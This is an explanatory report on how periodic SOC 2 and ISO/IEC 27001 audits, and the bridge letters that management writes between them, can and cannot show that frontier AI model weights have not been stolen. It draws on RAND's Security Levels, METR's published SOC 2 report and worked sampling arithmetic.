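# Periodic third-party audits and the security of frontier AI model weights between audits

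## Model weights, their attackers and what an audit is asked to show

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Many of the companies that train frontier models, meaning models at least as capable as the best of their time, keep the weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Customers, insurers and governments have reasons to care whether the weights stay secret, but they cannot inspect a company's security themselves, so they rely on audits. An outside firm examines the company's security at intervals, usually once a year, and reports what it found. The company's management writes its own letter to cover the time since the last report.

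Businesses of all kinds use this arrangement to reassure each other about payroll systems and customer databases. Model weights are a more unusual asset to protect, and it is not obvious how much an outsider can conclude about their security between audits from a yearly report and a letter.

### Why a copy is valuable, and why nobody can take it back

In an interview for SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, the security researchers Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav described weights as a very long series of numbers, sometimes trillions, that hold everything the model learned from its training data. Producing them is expensive. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a non-profit research organisation in California, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Newer models have long since overtaken both. A thief avoids the training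 costs, the data collection and the research. He still needs computers to run the model, at an estimated 2024 cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). He also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but he may be able to work that out from the weights.

Someone who steals the weights also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that sells access can refuse a request, close an account or log what a customer asked, but it can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the theft of a training method. A stolen method is useful only to a thief who has the computers, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a stolen weight file works at once, and the thief can then retrain it for his own purposes.

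Another way to obtain a model's abilities is distillation, in which someone puts a great many questions to the model and trains a second model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that three US security agencies accuse six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation is a serious matter for the developers, but it does not count as exfiltration, which here means the unauthorised copying of the weights out of the systems that should hold them.

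Unlike the victims of most security failures, the owner of stolen model weights has no way to repair the damage. A bank can cancel a stolen card, a company can change a leaked password, and a hospital can use backups to restore files that criminals have encrypted. But a stolen copy of the weights runs on any sufficiently powerful hardware and keeps working after the owner trains a better model. RAND (2024) counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both leaks were discovered because the copies appeared in public.

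A thief who keeps the copy to himself gives no such notice, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged and the model goes on answering customers as before. SecurityWeek reported from the same interview that a skilled intruder could enter, take the weights and leave unnoticed. Known cases are a poor guide to how often this happens. RAND (2024) holds that most advanced, long-running intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed thought that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that testimony, but if it is even roughly right, a company's clean public record is weak evidence that its weights are safe.

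The defender has one advantage in the size of the weights. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so they are harder to steal unnoticed than a password or an idea. But this helps only if someone is monitoring the routes by which data can leave while the theft is happening.

### RAND's five Security Levels

Calling model weights secure means little without naming the attackers they are secure against. People in the field now use a scale from RAND (2024). The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 methods that could help an attacker reach a set of weights, from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribing employees and armed break-ins. They sorted possible attackers into five classes by skill, time and money, and asked the experts how feasible each method was for each class. They then assigned each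 safeguard to the lowest Security Level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it protects against, and adjusted the assignments after further rounds of consultation. The scale has five levels, SL1 to SL5, and each includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers whom the defences should stop | Rough size of a single operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with some limited professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
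| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far less money but real access |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus the resources of a state |
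| SL5 | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The safeguards get more intrusive at each level. At SL2 the weights are stored only on servers, never on laptops, and the company logs every sensitive interaction with them. SL3 adds approval by more than one person, and software that lets staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy. At SL4 hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. At SL5 the weights, except those in production use, are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND (2024) judged that no company could reach SL5 at the time. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since begun to write a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which credits the RAND study with the terminology.

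The definitions of the security levels are less firm than their numbering suggests. An SL4 system "can likely thwart most" of the standard operations that leading states mount, and the top states can each run more than a hundred such operations a year. An SL5 system is only one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most attacks. The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 safeguards would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined top state.

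Attackers' capabilities are also changing. In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the 2024 study, expects AI models to strengthen attackers who have few resources of their own. If he is right, ten people with a million dollars can do more now than they could when the experts gave their scores, and unchanged safeguards that met SL3 in 2024 may fall short of it today.

RAND (2024) describes the security levels as benchmarks to guide a security team's thinking, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. So before anyone can audit a company against SL3, somebody has to turn the level into specific requirements that a tester can mark as met or unmet.

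### Who takes part in an audit

A pharmacy inspection illustrates the parts of an audit. The pharmacy keeps its strong painkillers in a locked cabinet, and two members of staff must sign the register whenever one of them opens the cabinet. This rule is a control, a specific safeguard that someone can test. The pharmacy is the company under audit, and the inspector who visits once a year is the auditor. The relying party is the insurer, who reads the inspector's conclusion and sets a premium without ever seeing the register. Unlike the pharmacy, a company under commercial audit usually chooses its auditor and pays the fee.

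The inspector can ask two questions about the rule. The first is about its design, meaning whether it would stop a single dishonest employee from stealing if the staff followed it. A two-signature rule would pass if there were only one key, but not if every employee had a key at home. The second is about operating effectiveness, meaning whether the rule worked in practice. To answer it, the inspector has to check that the register has both signatures for every day, including bank holidays.

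The inspector will not check every line. If the staff opened the cabinet 300 times in a year, she might pick 25 of those occasions at random. If three of the 300 lack a second signature, she has about a 77 per cent chance of missing all three. If half of them lack it, she is almost certain to notice. Auditors accept limits of this kind. A full audit opinion expresses reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute confidence that the controls had no failing serious enough to mislead the people who rely on the opinion. The insurer gets a judgement about the cabinet over the past year, which does not guarantee that the controls worked on any particular afternoon and does not cover the time after the inspection.

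### Two claims that are easy to confuse

When an AI company tells a customer that its security has passed an audit, the customer is likely to hear that the weights are safe. That impression combines two claims:

- (a) the controls that the auditor tested still work today;
- (b) no one has taken the weights.

Suppose a company requires two senior engineers to approve any access to the weights. In January a researcher, with both approvals, copies the weights to a test server to measure the model's speed, then forgets about the copy. An auditor tests the approval control in the spring and finds nothing wrong, and the control keeps working all summer. In July an intruder finds the test server. Claim (a) is true and claim (b) is false. RAND (2024) warns that if a second, less secure copy exists, a thief can still take the weights however good the rest of the security is.

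In a second version of the story, there is no forgotten copy, but a software update in June switches off the second approval and nobody notices. For weeks, any engineer could have copied the weights alone. None did, and no outsider got in. This time (b) is true and (a) is false.

Model weights can be stolen even when every control works as designed, because the controls are designed to stop most attempts, not all of them. As an invented example, if the defences stop 95 in 100 attempts and the company faces ten independent attempts in a year, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent. An auditor could test the defences every day and find them working as designed, and the company would still have about a 40 per cent chance of losing its weights by the end of the year.

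They also behave differently over time. Claim (a) can lapse in June and become true again in August, once someone repairs the approval system. Once claim (b) becomes false, it stays false, whatever the next audit finds. The two claims also need different kinds of evidence. An auditor can check (a) by trying the control and looking at records of it working, but for (b) she has to establish that something never happened, by any route, including routes nobody thought to list. The pharmacy inspector can count the pills, and if the stock matches the register, then probably nobody has stolen any. Counting doesn't reveal the theft of weights, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place.

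### What would make the assurance credible

In the rest of this report, assurance is credible when it rests on evidence that a sceptical outsider could accept without trusting the company's word. The company's honesty is not enough, because an honest company may be wrong about its own network, as the one with the forgotten test server was. The outsider also cannot tell an honest company from a dishonest one.

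On AI safety claims in general, The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* observed that consumers and governments currently have to trust what the companies say. The institute is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage set up to promote outside audits, so it is an interested party. AVERI proposes to grade audits by how much confidence they justify. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), the lowest grade involves some outside testing with limited access, which is close to current practice, and the highest should be good enough for a treaty between states that do not trust each other.

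Even with plenty of access, an auditor may be misled, because a company can behave differently while it is being audited. In a conversation about AVERI's plans, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran clean only during them. A company has plenty of notice of an annual audit, so its approvals may be in order when an auditor is likely to ask for them but not during the rest of the year.

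Publishing all the evidence would help thieves. RAND (2024) accepts that companies hold a good deal of information about their defences that they cannot responsibly share, which is why an auditor stands between the company and the relying party. The sceptic then has to ask how the auditor reached her conclusion. If she tested the control herself, or drew her own sample from a complete record, her conclusion carries some weight for claim (a) over the period she examined. If she read a summary prepared by the company's staff, it carries little more weight than their word. For claim (b), the sceptic would also want a record of what left every system that held a copy of the weights. That record would have to cover the days when no auditor was there and be stored where the company's staff could not alter it without someone outside noticing.

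## How a periodic security audit is carried out and reported

Companies that sell services over the internet commonly offer customers a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report on their security, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, or both. An accounting firm writes the SOC 2 report under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and it can run to dozens of pages. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and the certificate may fit on one page.

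### What the company decides before any testing

When an AI company that sells access to a model wants a SOC 2 report, its management first describes the system it wants the auditor to examine, meaning the servers, software, staff, data and procedures that deliver the service. The AICPA's *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria* (2025) set out nine criteria for this description. *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019), from the accounting firm Plante Moran, singles out two as new, which require a company to disclose its main commitments to customers and its system incidents. Those incidents could include theft of the model's weights, but management can only disclose incidents that somebody noticed.

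Management is responsible for the description even when someone else writes it. According to Linford & Co, a firm that performs these audits, the auditor often drafts the text and the company then reviews it for completeness and accuracy. In those cases, the auditor gives an opinion on a document their own firm wrote from facts the company's staff supplied.

The description also fixes the scope. According to the AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a SOC 2 examination generally covers one or more systems that provide services, rather than the whole organisation. For an AI company, those might be the servers that answer customers' requests. The machines on which researchers train new models and keep spare copies of the weights could fall outside the scope, as could a forgotten test server. So the first thing to look for in any developer's report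 is what it covers. The AICPA's SOC for Cybersecurity examination is broader and generally covers an organisation's entire security programme.

Management also chooses whether the examination covers suppliers. If the company rents its servers from a cloud provider, it can include the provider's controls or leave them out under the carve-out method. SOC for Cybersecurity doesn't allow that method, because management is responsible for every control in the programme, whoever operates it.

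The auditor will judge the controls against the criteria in the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), which are sorted into the five categories named in the title. Only security is compulsory, according to *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report* by the audit firm Crowe. That category is broad enough to cover model weights, since it includes controls that prevent or detect "theft or other unauthorized removal of information". Confidentiality would also fit, since it covers trade secrets and intellectual property, but a company may leave it out.

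There are 33 security criteria. One is that the company limits who can move or remove information, and another is that it monitors its systems for signs of malicious acts. Unlike RAND's Security Levels, the criteria don't specify classes of attacker. They also don't prescribe particular safeguards. The AICPA provides "points of focus" to help people apply each criterion, but nobody has to check whether a company has addressed every point.

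Many of the criteria also contain the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, the AICPA ties those objectives to the company's commitments to its customers and the system requirements that follow from them. This suits a payroll service, whose customers want to know that it will keep its promises about their data. It works less well for model weights, because they belong to the AI company and a customer contract may cover the customer's documents in detail without mentioning the model. An examination built around those commitments could be thorough and still barely cover the security of the weights.

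The auditor has some power to object to the company's stated commitments. The AICPA's guide for SOC 2 auditors lists assessing whether those commitments are appropriate among the conditions for taking on the work, according to the table of contents on the website of the bookseller World of Books. But the commitments are made to customers. A government worried about a foreign intelligence service has no contract with the company, and nobody has to write the description with that government in mind.

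### Testing a control

Once the criteria are settled, management lists the controls it believes meet each one. One such control might be a rule that two senior engineers must approve any access to the weights. Varsity Tutors' *Tests of Controls*, a lesson for auditing students, lists four ways to test a control, which are inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and reperformance (repeating the procedure). It adds that inquiry alone is not enough.

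Inquiry means questioning staff, such as asking the engineer who runs the approval system how it works and what happens when an approver is on holiday. The auditor learns how the staff understand the rule, but a conclusion based on inquiry alone would depend on what the company told her.

Observation means that the auditor watches someone do the work. She might sit beside a researcher who needs the weights and see that he gets access only after a second engineer approves his request. Most people follow a rule while an auditor is watching, so she learns more about how the process runs than about how often staff skip it.

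To inspect the records, the auditor picks perhaps 25 occasions from the past year and checks that each approval has two signatures, both dated before the access. If she picks them from the approval system's list, she can find approvals with a missing signature, but not cases where somebody reached the weights without asking for approval. To find those, she has to start from the storage server's log of who opened the files and look for a matching approval for each entry. The company may call both exercises a test of the same control.

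In reperformance, the auditor tests the control herself. She has an engineer submit a request with a single approval and checks that the system refuses it. This is strong evidence because she doesn't have to trust anyone's account or paperwork, but it only shows how the system behaved at the time of the test. A system that refuses the request in November could have accepted single approvals for most of July.

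### Exceptions and the opinion

If one of the 25 approvals lacks a second signature, the auditor records an exception, meaning a case where the control did not work as described. She then has to judge how much it matters. A manager may have approved the request by email and forgotten to enter it in the system, or the researcher may have approved his own request under a colleague's account.

An auditor can list several exceptions in a report and still conclude that the controls worked, because she gives her opinion "in all material respects". If the failures are serious enough, she qualifies the opinion by stating where the controls fell short or, in the worst case, concludes that they did not meet the criteria. People often say that a company "passed" or "has" SOC 2, which doesn't distinguish a report with no exceptions from one with a page of them.

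Someone relying on an audit needs the pages that list the tests and their results, but may not get them. A SOC 2 report is restricted to the company and to parties who know enough about the system to understand the report, such as customers, business partners and regulators. The AICPA's SOC 3 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls worked but omits the detailed description of the tests. Someone who reads only the SOC 3 report has to trust the auditor's judgement about the exceptions.

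### Type 1 and Type 2

A SOC 2 Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed as of a single date. According to the AICPA's criteria, it gives no opinion on whether they operated effectively and no detailed account of tests. In the earlier pharmacy example, this is like an inspector approving the two-signature rule without checking the register to see whether staff followed it.

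A SOC 2 Type 2 report adds the register. It applies to an audit period, commonly several months or a year, and has three parts:

- management's description of the system;
- management's written assertion that the description is accurate, and that the controls were well designed and worked throughout the period;
- the auditor's report, which gives an opinion on those same matters and describes the tests and their results.

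The claim that controls worked throughout the year is strong for the evidence behind it. The auditor collected evidence from different points in the year and concluded, with reasonable assurance, that the controls also worked between those points. That conclusion is sensible for a control that works in much the same way every day, but weaker for one that someone can switch off for an hour and then switch back on.

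### METR's report as an example

METR, a non-profit research organisation in California that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm by acting on their own, has published a complete SOC 2 report on its website. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a Type 1 report on the platform that its staff, then about 30 people, use to test AI models. The platform connects to the large AI providers and includes a service that relays requests to models, but METR's description doesn't mention a store of frontier weights. The most sensitive information METR lists includes what its partners tell it in confidence, such as the existence and performance of unreleased models. The report therefore shows what a SOC 2 report looks like but doesn't provide evidence of how well anyone protects weights.

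The auditor, Insight Assurance of Tampa, Florida, gave its opinion on the controls as of August 1, 2025, and signed it on December 16. The opinion therefore did not cover the 137 days before it was signed.

Insight Assurance concluded that METR's description was fair and that METR's controls were suitably designed to give reasonable assurance that METR would meet its commitments. The second conclusion was conditional on METR's controls operating effectively on that date and on METR's cloud provider applying the controls that METR assumed it was applying. The auditor did not give an opinion on whether either condition was met.

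METR rents its servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and used the carve-out method, so the examination left out AWS's controls. METR assumes that AWS guards the data centres and destroys old hardware properly. Under the criterion on physical access, METR lists no controls and refers the reader to AWS. METR reads AWS's SOC 2 report once a year, so an outsider who relies on METR's report also relies on AWS's audit, which has its own dates and scope. METR also excluded its developer sandboxes (separate spaces where engineers try out code) and all accounts outside the live platform.

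Such exclusions are ordinary, but they would matter a great deal at a company that holds frontier weights, because an engineer's sandbox might hold one of the less secure copies that RAND warns about.

Most of the report's second half lists controls under the 33 criteria. Every quarter, METR reviews who has access to its systems, and it tests its incident response plan at least once a year. Staff who leave should lose their access within three days, and METR aims to install critical security patches within three days of identifying them. One control can serve several criteria, and METR's annual risk assessment appears under six of them, so the length of such a list doesn't reliably indicate how many separate safeguards there are.

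Because this is a Type 1 report, it lists the controls but not the auditor's tests, sample sizes or exceptions. A reader learns that METR has a quarterly access review and that the auditor considered the controls well designed, but not whether the last four reviews took place.

The SOC 2 criterion closest to exfiltration requires an organisation to restrict "the transmission, movement, and removal of information" to authorised people and processes. METR lists three controls under it: encrypting portable devices, managing mobile devices centrally, and encrypting confidential data sent over public networks. These are reasonable precautions against lost laptops and intercepted messages, but none of them would stop, slow or measure a large transfer by someone who already had access. METR's other controls, such as intrusion detection, might detect such a transfer. Still, an auditor accepted a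 set of controls in which nothing under this criterion limits how much data can leave, whereas RAND's scale requires such a limit, built into hardware, at SL4. SOC 2 reports and RAND's Security Levels measure different things, so a company could have a SOC 2 report without coming near the higher Security Levels.

Insight Assurance also included a warning about the future. Anyone who projects its conclusions forward runs the risk that controls "may become inadequate because of changes in conditions", or that staff may follow the procedures less carefully. METR's own part of the report shows how soon conditions can change. After August 1, METR moved its main internal work from an older system, Vivaria, to Inspect Action. METR adds that no significant incident had affected its services since that date. Both statements come from METR's management, and the auditor's opinion, which speaks as of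 August 1, does not vouch for them. (Companies often put statements of this kind in a separate bridge letter.)

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a conclusion about an AI company can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want every finding to come with the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse when a key condition no longer holds. METR's report meets the first requirement, since the opinion sets out its two conditions plainly. But if one of them failed in January, someone reading the report in March could not learn that from it.

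### The three-year cycle of ISO/IEC 27001

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers a company's information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to identify risks and decide what to do about them. The company hires a certification body, which audits the system and issues the certificate.

Certification bodies follow the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces the standard's clauses one by one in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). ISO/IEC 27006-1 (ISO, 2024) adds requirements for bodies that certify information security.

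The first audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors judge whether the company is ready and point out anything they might later class as a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement. The company then has time to fix these problems before the second stage. If it passes that stage, the certification body issues a certificate and a three-year cycle begins. Auditors carry out surveillance audits in the first and second years and a full recertification audit in the third, before the certificate expires. TÜV NORD CERT, a German certification body, sets out the same cycle in its terms for several other ISO management standards.

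Annual surveillance audits can be more than a year apart. The first must take place within 12 months of the decision to certify, and after that there must be at least one per calendar year. A company certified at the end of November 2025 could have its first surveillance audit in March 2026 and its second in November 2027, 20 months later. Most certification bodies probably keep closer to a yearly schedule.

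Surveillance audits are also lighter than the first audit. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, compares them to snapshots. Each year, the auditors check the standard's clauses on how the company runs its management system, but only a sample of the specific safeguards in Annex A. For each safeguard they choose, they look at only a sample of the records. In a given year, they may therefore not check a safeguard that matters a great deal for model weights.

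The certification body must agree the audit dates with the company in advance. It also tells the company who the auditors are. The company may object to any of them, but the certification body only has to change the team if the objection is valid. During the visit, a guide from the company normally accompanies each auditor, under instructions not to influence the audit. These arrangements are sensible when both sides want an accurate result, but they offer little protection against a company that tightens its security only for the visit, much as Volkswagen's cars ran their full emissions controls only during tests.

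The audit ends with a closing meeting, where ISO's rules require the auditors to tell the client's management that their evidence came from a sample, which introduces some uncertainty. The relying party does not attend and usually sees only the certificate, which must show the company's name, the standard, the scope and the expiry date, among other things, but need not include this warning. The detailed report goes to the client, and the certification body cannot share information about a particular client with outsiders without that client's written consent, unless the law or a contract provides otherwise. A customer who holds a full Type 2 report is better informed in this respect than one who holds only an ISO certificate, because the report describes the tests and gives their results.

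Between visits, the certification body relies on the company, which must report "without delay" anything that may affect whether its management system still meets the standard. The rulebook's examples are changes to ownership, key staff, sites, scope and the management system itself. A serious breach could well fall under this general duty too, but a company can't report a theft that nobody has noticed. The rules also forbid a company to use its certificate in a way that suggests the auditors have certified a product or service. An AI company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can fairly tell customers that it manages security in an organised way, but it can't present the certificate as a judgement on the model or as proof that nobody else has a copy of the weights.

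### What a sample of 25 can find

Both kinds of audit rely on samples, so much of what a relying party can conclude depends on how likely a sample is to include a fault. If 5 per cent of a company's access approvals are faulty and the auditor picks 25 at random from a long list, the chance that all 25 are sound is 0.95^25, or about 28 per cent. The auditor therefore has about a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one fault, and would need to check 59 approvals to raise that to 95 per cent.

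Now suppose the company has approved 10,000 requests over the year, all legitimate except one from a thief. The chance that a sample of 25 includes the thief's request is 25 in 10,000, or 0.25 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of including it, the auditor would have to check 9,500 of the 10,000.

| Share of approvals with something wrong | Chance that a sample of 25 misses them all | Chance that a sample of 60 misses them all |
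|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.4 per cent | Almost nil |
| 10 per cent | 7 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 28 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 78 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 1 approval in 10,000 | 99.75 per cent | 99.4 per cent |

If anything, the figures for a single theft overstate the audit's chance of detecting it. They give the chance that the auditor's sample includes the thief's approval, but she would still have to recognise it. If he approved his own request with passwords stolen from two senior engineers, the record would show two names and the right dates, and she would mark it as evidence that the control worked. If he got in through a flaw in the storage software, he never made a request, so there would be no approval for her to find, however large the sample.

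An auditor can improve her odds of finding a theft by choosing some items deliberately, such as every access between midnight and five in the morning or every transfer above a certain size. This is closer to an investigation than to random sampling, and it works only if she can guess what a theft would look like and the company kept records that would show it. It also serves a somewhat different purpose from a random sample, which is used to estimate how often the control fails and does that reasonably well with 25 items.

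### A lapse that has already ended

A Type 2 examination can reveal that a control stopped working and was later repaired. In the earlier example, a software update switched off the company's second approval in June. If an engineer noticed after eight weeks and restored it in August, and nobody told the auditor, a Type 1 examination in September would find that two approvals were required, and the lapse would not appear in the report.

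A Type 2 examination of the whole year would very probably catch the lapse. If staff opened the weights equally often in every week, about 15 per cent of the year's accesses fell within those eight weeks. If all of those accesses went through on a single approval, a random sample of 25 from the whole year would include at least one of them about 98 per cent of the time. The auditor would find the missing signature, ask about it, and probably discover that it was one of many. A relying party who read the results would learn that for part of the year one engineer acting alone could have copied the weights.

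Sampling is more likely to miss a short lapse. If the engineer had noticed the lapse after a week, the same sample would miss it about 62 per cent of the time. Sampling also depends on the records still existing when the auditor asks for them. METR, for instance, keeps some of its security logs for at least a year, which is long enough for an annual audit if the auditor starts on time.

Looking back in this way also gives the company a reason to search its records and a place to start. Once the auditor has established that the second approval was off from June to August, the security team can check every access and large transfer in that period rather than a whole year of records. It may find nothing, or it may find that someone copied the weights in July and has had them for months.

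## Letters that cover the time since the last audit

A Type 2 report is already out of date when a customer first reads it, because the auditor needs time to write it after the audit period ends. Microsoft says this takes about six weeks for its Azure cloud service. The next report may then be a year away. To cover the time in between, many companies send customers a bridge letter, also called a gap letter, in which management states what has changed in its controls since the audit period ended.

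Bridge letters come from financial auditing. Suppose a manufacturer pays another company to run its payroll. The manufacturer's financial year ends on December 31, and its auditor wants to know that the payroll company's controls worked all year, but the payroll company's latest report stops at September 30. The auditor has evidence for nine months, and the payroll company writes a letter about the other three. Salesforce's *SOC 1 Bridge (Gap) Letter* keeps close to this purpose. Salesforce offers the letter only for its SOC 1 report, which deals with controls that affect customers' financial statements. It releases one each quarter and won't write one for a particular customer. Using a bridge letter to judge whether model weights are safe goes beyond its original purpose of supporting year-end accounts.

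### Who writes the letter

The company writes and signs the letter on its own letterhead, according to Linford & Co's *What Are Bridge (aka Gap) Letters*. *How bridge letters help mind the gap between audit periods*, by Foster-Key and Behl of the audit firm Grant Thornton, adds that auditors do not prepare, sign or validate the letter, and that it contains no independent test results. The signatory is typically an executive such as the head of security or finance. Ciferi, a website for audit practitioners, recommends a signatory with both the authority and the knowledge to make the statements, and treats a refusal by senior management as a warning sign. At an AI company, a finance chief has the authority to bind the company but may know little about the servers that hold the weights.

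The auditor doesn't sign a bridge letter because she has no evidence about the period it covers. *What Is a SOC 2 Bridge Letter?*, by the compliance software company Drata, explains that the auditor doesn't know whether the controls worked after the audit period or whether the company changed them. To find out, she would have to draw samples and test them, which would amount to a small audit that she could issue a report on. If she signed without testing, readers would mistake management's statements for her own.

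Some readers still make that mistake, and the industry's explanations don't always help. Thoropass, another compliance company, says that the accounting firm most commonly issues the letter, then says almost immediately that the auditor will not issue it.

A query on the forum of Auth0, a login service provider, looks like an exception. In *SOC 2 Type II FY26 Auditor vs. Bridge Letter Auditor Mismatch*, kpryce wrote that Ernst & Young had audited the latest SOC 2 report but that the bridge letter "appears to be issued by Schellman", a different audit firm. The reply attributed this to a change of auditor and called the Schellman letter the correct one to use. Neither post reproduces the letter, so the exchange doesn't establish who wrote it. Schellman may have written it, or management may have written it and named Schellman as the next auditor. A customer in this position should check who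 signed the letter and whether it describes any tests. Without tests, an audit firm's name on the letter is not evidence that the controls worked.

### A specimen letter

According to the audit firm I.S. Partners, the AICPA has published no official template, so the wording varies. The letter below is invented, but it covers the items usually listed in guides such as CompliancePoint's *What is a SOC 2 Bridge Letter?*.

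| Sentence in the letter | What management commits itself to | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| "Marlow & Reed audited our latest SOC 2 Type 2 report, for October 1, 2024 to September 30, 2025." | The report exists, with that auditor and those dates | The report, which a customer can ask to see |
| "This letter covers October 1 to December 31, 2025." | Its statements apply to those 92 days and no others | None needed |
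| "We have made no material changes to the controls in the report." | Nobody has changed a control in a way that management considers important | The company's change records, and management's judgement |
| "To the best of our knowledge, the controls have continued to work." | Management honestly believes this | Whatever checks the staff ran, if any |
| "We know of no security incident that would alter the auditor's conclusions." | Management is not hiding an incident of that kind | Alerts and incident records |
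| "Our next report will cover the year to September 30, 2026, and we expect it that November." | Management plans another audit | A contract with the auditor, if the company has signed one |
| "No auditor has checked this letter, and it does not replace the report." | Nothing more; the sentence limits what the reader may infer | None needed |

Two companies could have very different grounds for signing the statement that their controls have kept working. One might have software that checks every access to the weights for two approvals and alerts the security team if either is missing. The other might have checked nothing since the auditor left. If a software update had switched off the second approval in October, the first company would have known within hours, while the other could have signed in good faith on December 31 without knowing.

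The sentence about material changes also covers only changes to controls. A researcher who leaves a copy of the weights on a test server hasn't changed a control, so management could know about the copy and still sign the letter. To inform readers about the weights, the letter would need to include details that the usual list omits, such as how many copies exist, which systems hold them, and whether the company has checked what left those systems.

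### Where the three-month limit comes from

CompliancePoint and Drata both give three months as the usual maximum period for a letter to cover. Foster-Key and Behl acknowledge that there is no formal guidance, but report that financial statement auditors generally wouldn't want to rely on a letter covering a longer period. Ciferi traces the limit to the manuals of large audit firms and to comments from inspectors who review auditors' files. By this convention, a letter alone is enough for a gap of up to three months, a gap of three to six months needs further checks, and beyond six months the report is stale. Ciferi justifies the limit by arguing that controls are unlikely to change undetected within a single quarter. That may be reasonable for a payroll system, but AI companies rebuild their research systems much more often.

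The auditing standard on the subject contains no such limit. The UK version, the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 402* (2018), applies to auditors whose clients depend on an outside service company. It requires the auditor to consider how long a period the tests covered and how much time has passed since, and notes that for certain purposes, older tests and tests of shorter periods provide less evidence. The length of the untested period is one of six factors in deciding what additional evidence the auditor needs. Others include the seriousness of the risk and any significant changes in systems, processes or staff. A two-week gap in which a company moved its weights to a new data centre could therefore call for more work than a four-month gap without significant changes.

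Under the standard, if the tested period lies entirely outside the year under audit, the auditor cannot rely on the tests for that year unless someone carries out other procedures. The manufacturer's auditor avoids this problem because nine of her twelve months overlap with the payroll company's report. Someone who asks whether the weights are protected today has no overlap, because every day the auditor tested is in the past. The three-month convention limits how much untested time an auditor will accept at the end of a mostly tested year, and it gives no reason to think that a control that worked in September protects the weights in December.

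The Financial Reporting Council is also wary of a service company's own confirmations. If the customer keeps no independent records, a confirmation of a balance only repeats what is in the service company's books, so it is not reliable evidence on its own. The Council was writing about account balances, but the same reasoning applies to weights, since outsiders have no records of their own to check the letter against.

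American SOC 2 reports, including the one on METR, warn against projecting their conclusions into the future. CompliancePoint's sample letter states that it is not an assurance report under the AICPA's standards.

### Stronger evidence for the same months

A customer's auditor can ask to extend the tests to the untested months. Under the UK standard, she can visit the service company and test the controls herself or send another auditor, if the company agrees. The testing need not take long if a control leaves good records, because a random sample of 25 accesses would almost certainly reveal a four-week lapse during the quarter.

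Another possibility is an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which an accountant carries out a list of steps the parties have agreed on and reports the findings without an overall opinion. One step might be to list every transfer of more than 100 gigabytes since October 1 from the systems that hold the weights, and to mark those without an approval. The advantage over a general test of controls is that the parties can choose steps that look for a theft. But the accountant does only what is on the list and depends on the company's logs, so she would miss a thief who copied the weights in small pieces or deleted the log entries.

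In a limited-assurance review, an accountant does less testing than for a full opinion and concludes only that nothing came to her attention to suggest a problem. A review is weaker than a Type 2 opinion but much better than a letter, because an independent accountant has done some testing. It may not always be available. The PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, once instructed practitioners not to accept a review of the effectiveness of internal control over compliance with specified requirements. That rule applied to financial years that began before June 2014 and was not specifically about security audits. Still, a customer who wants a review should first ask whether the auditor's current rules allow one.

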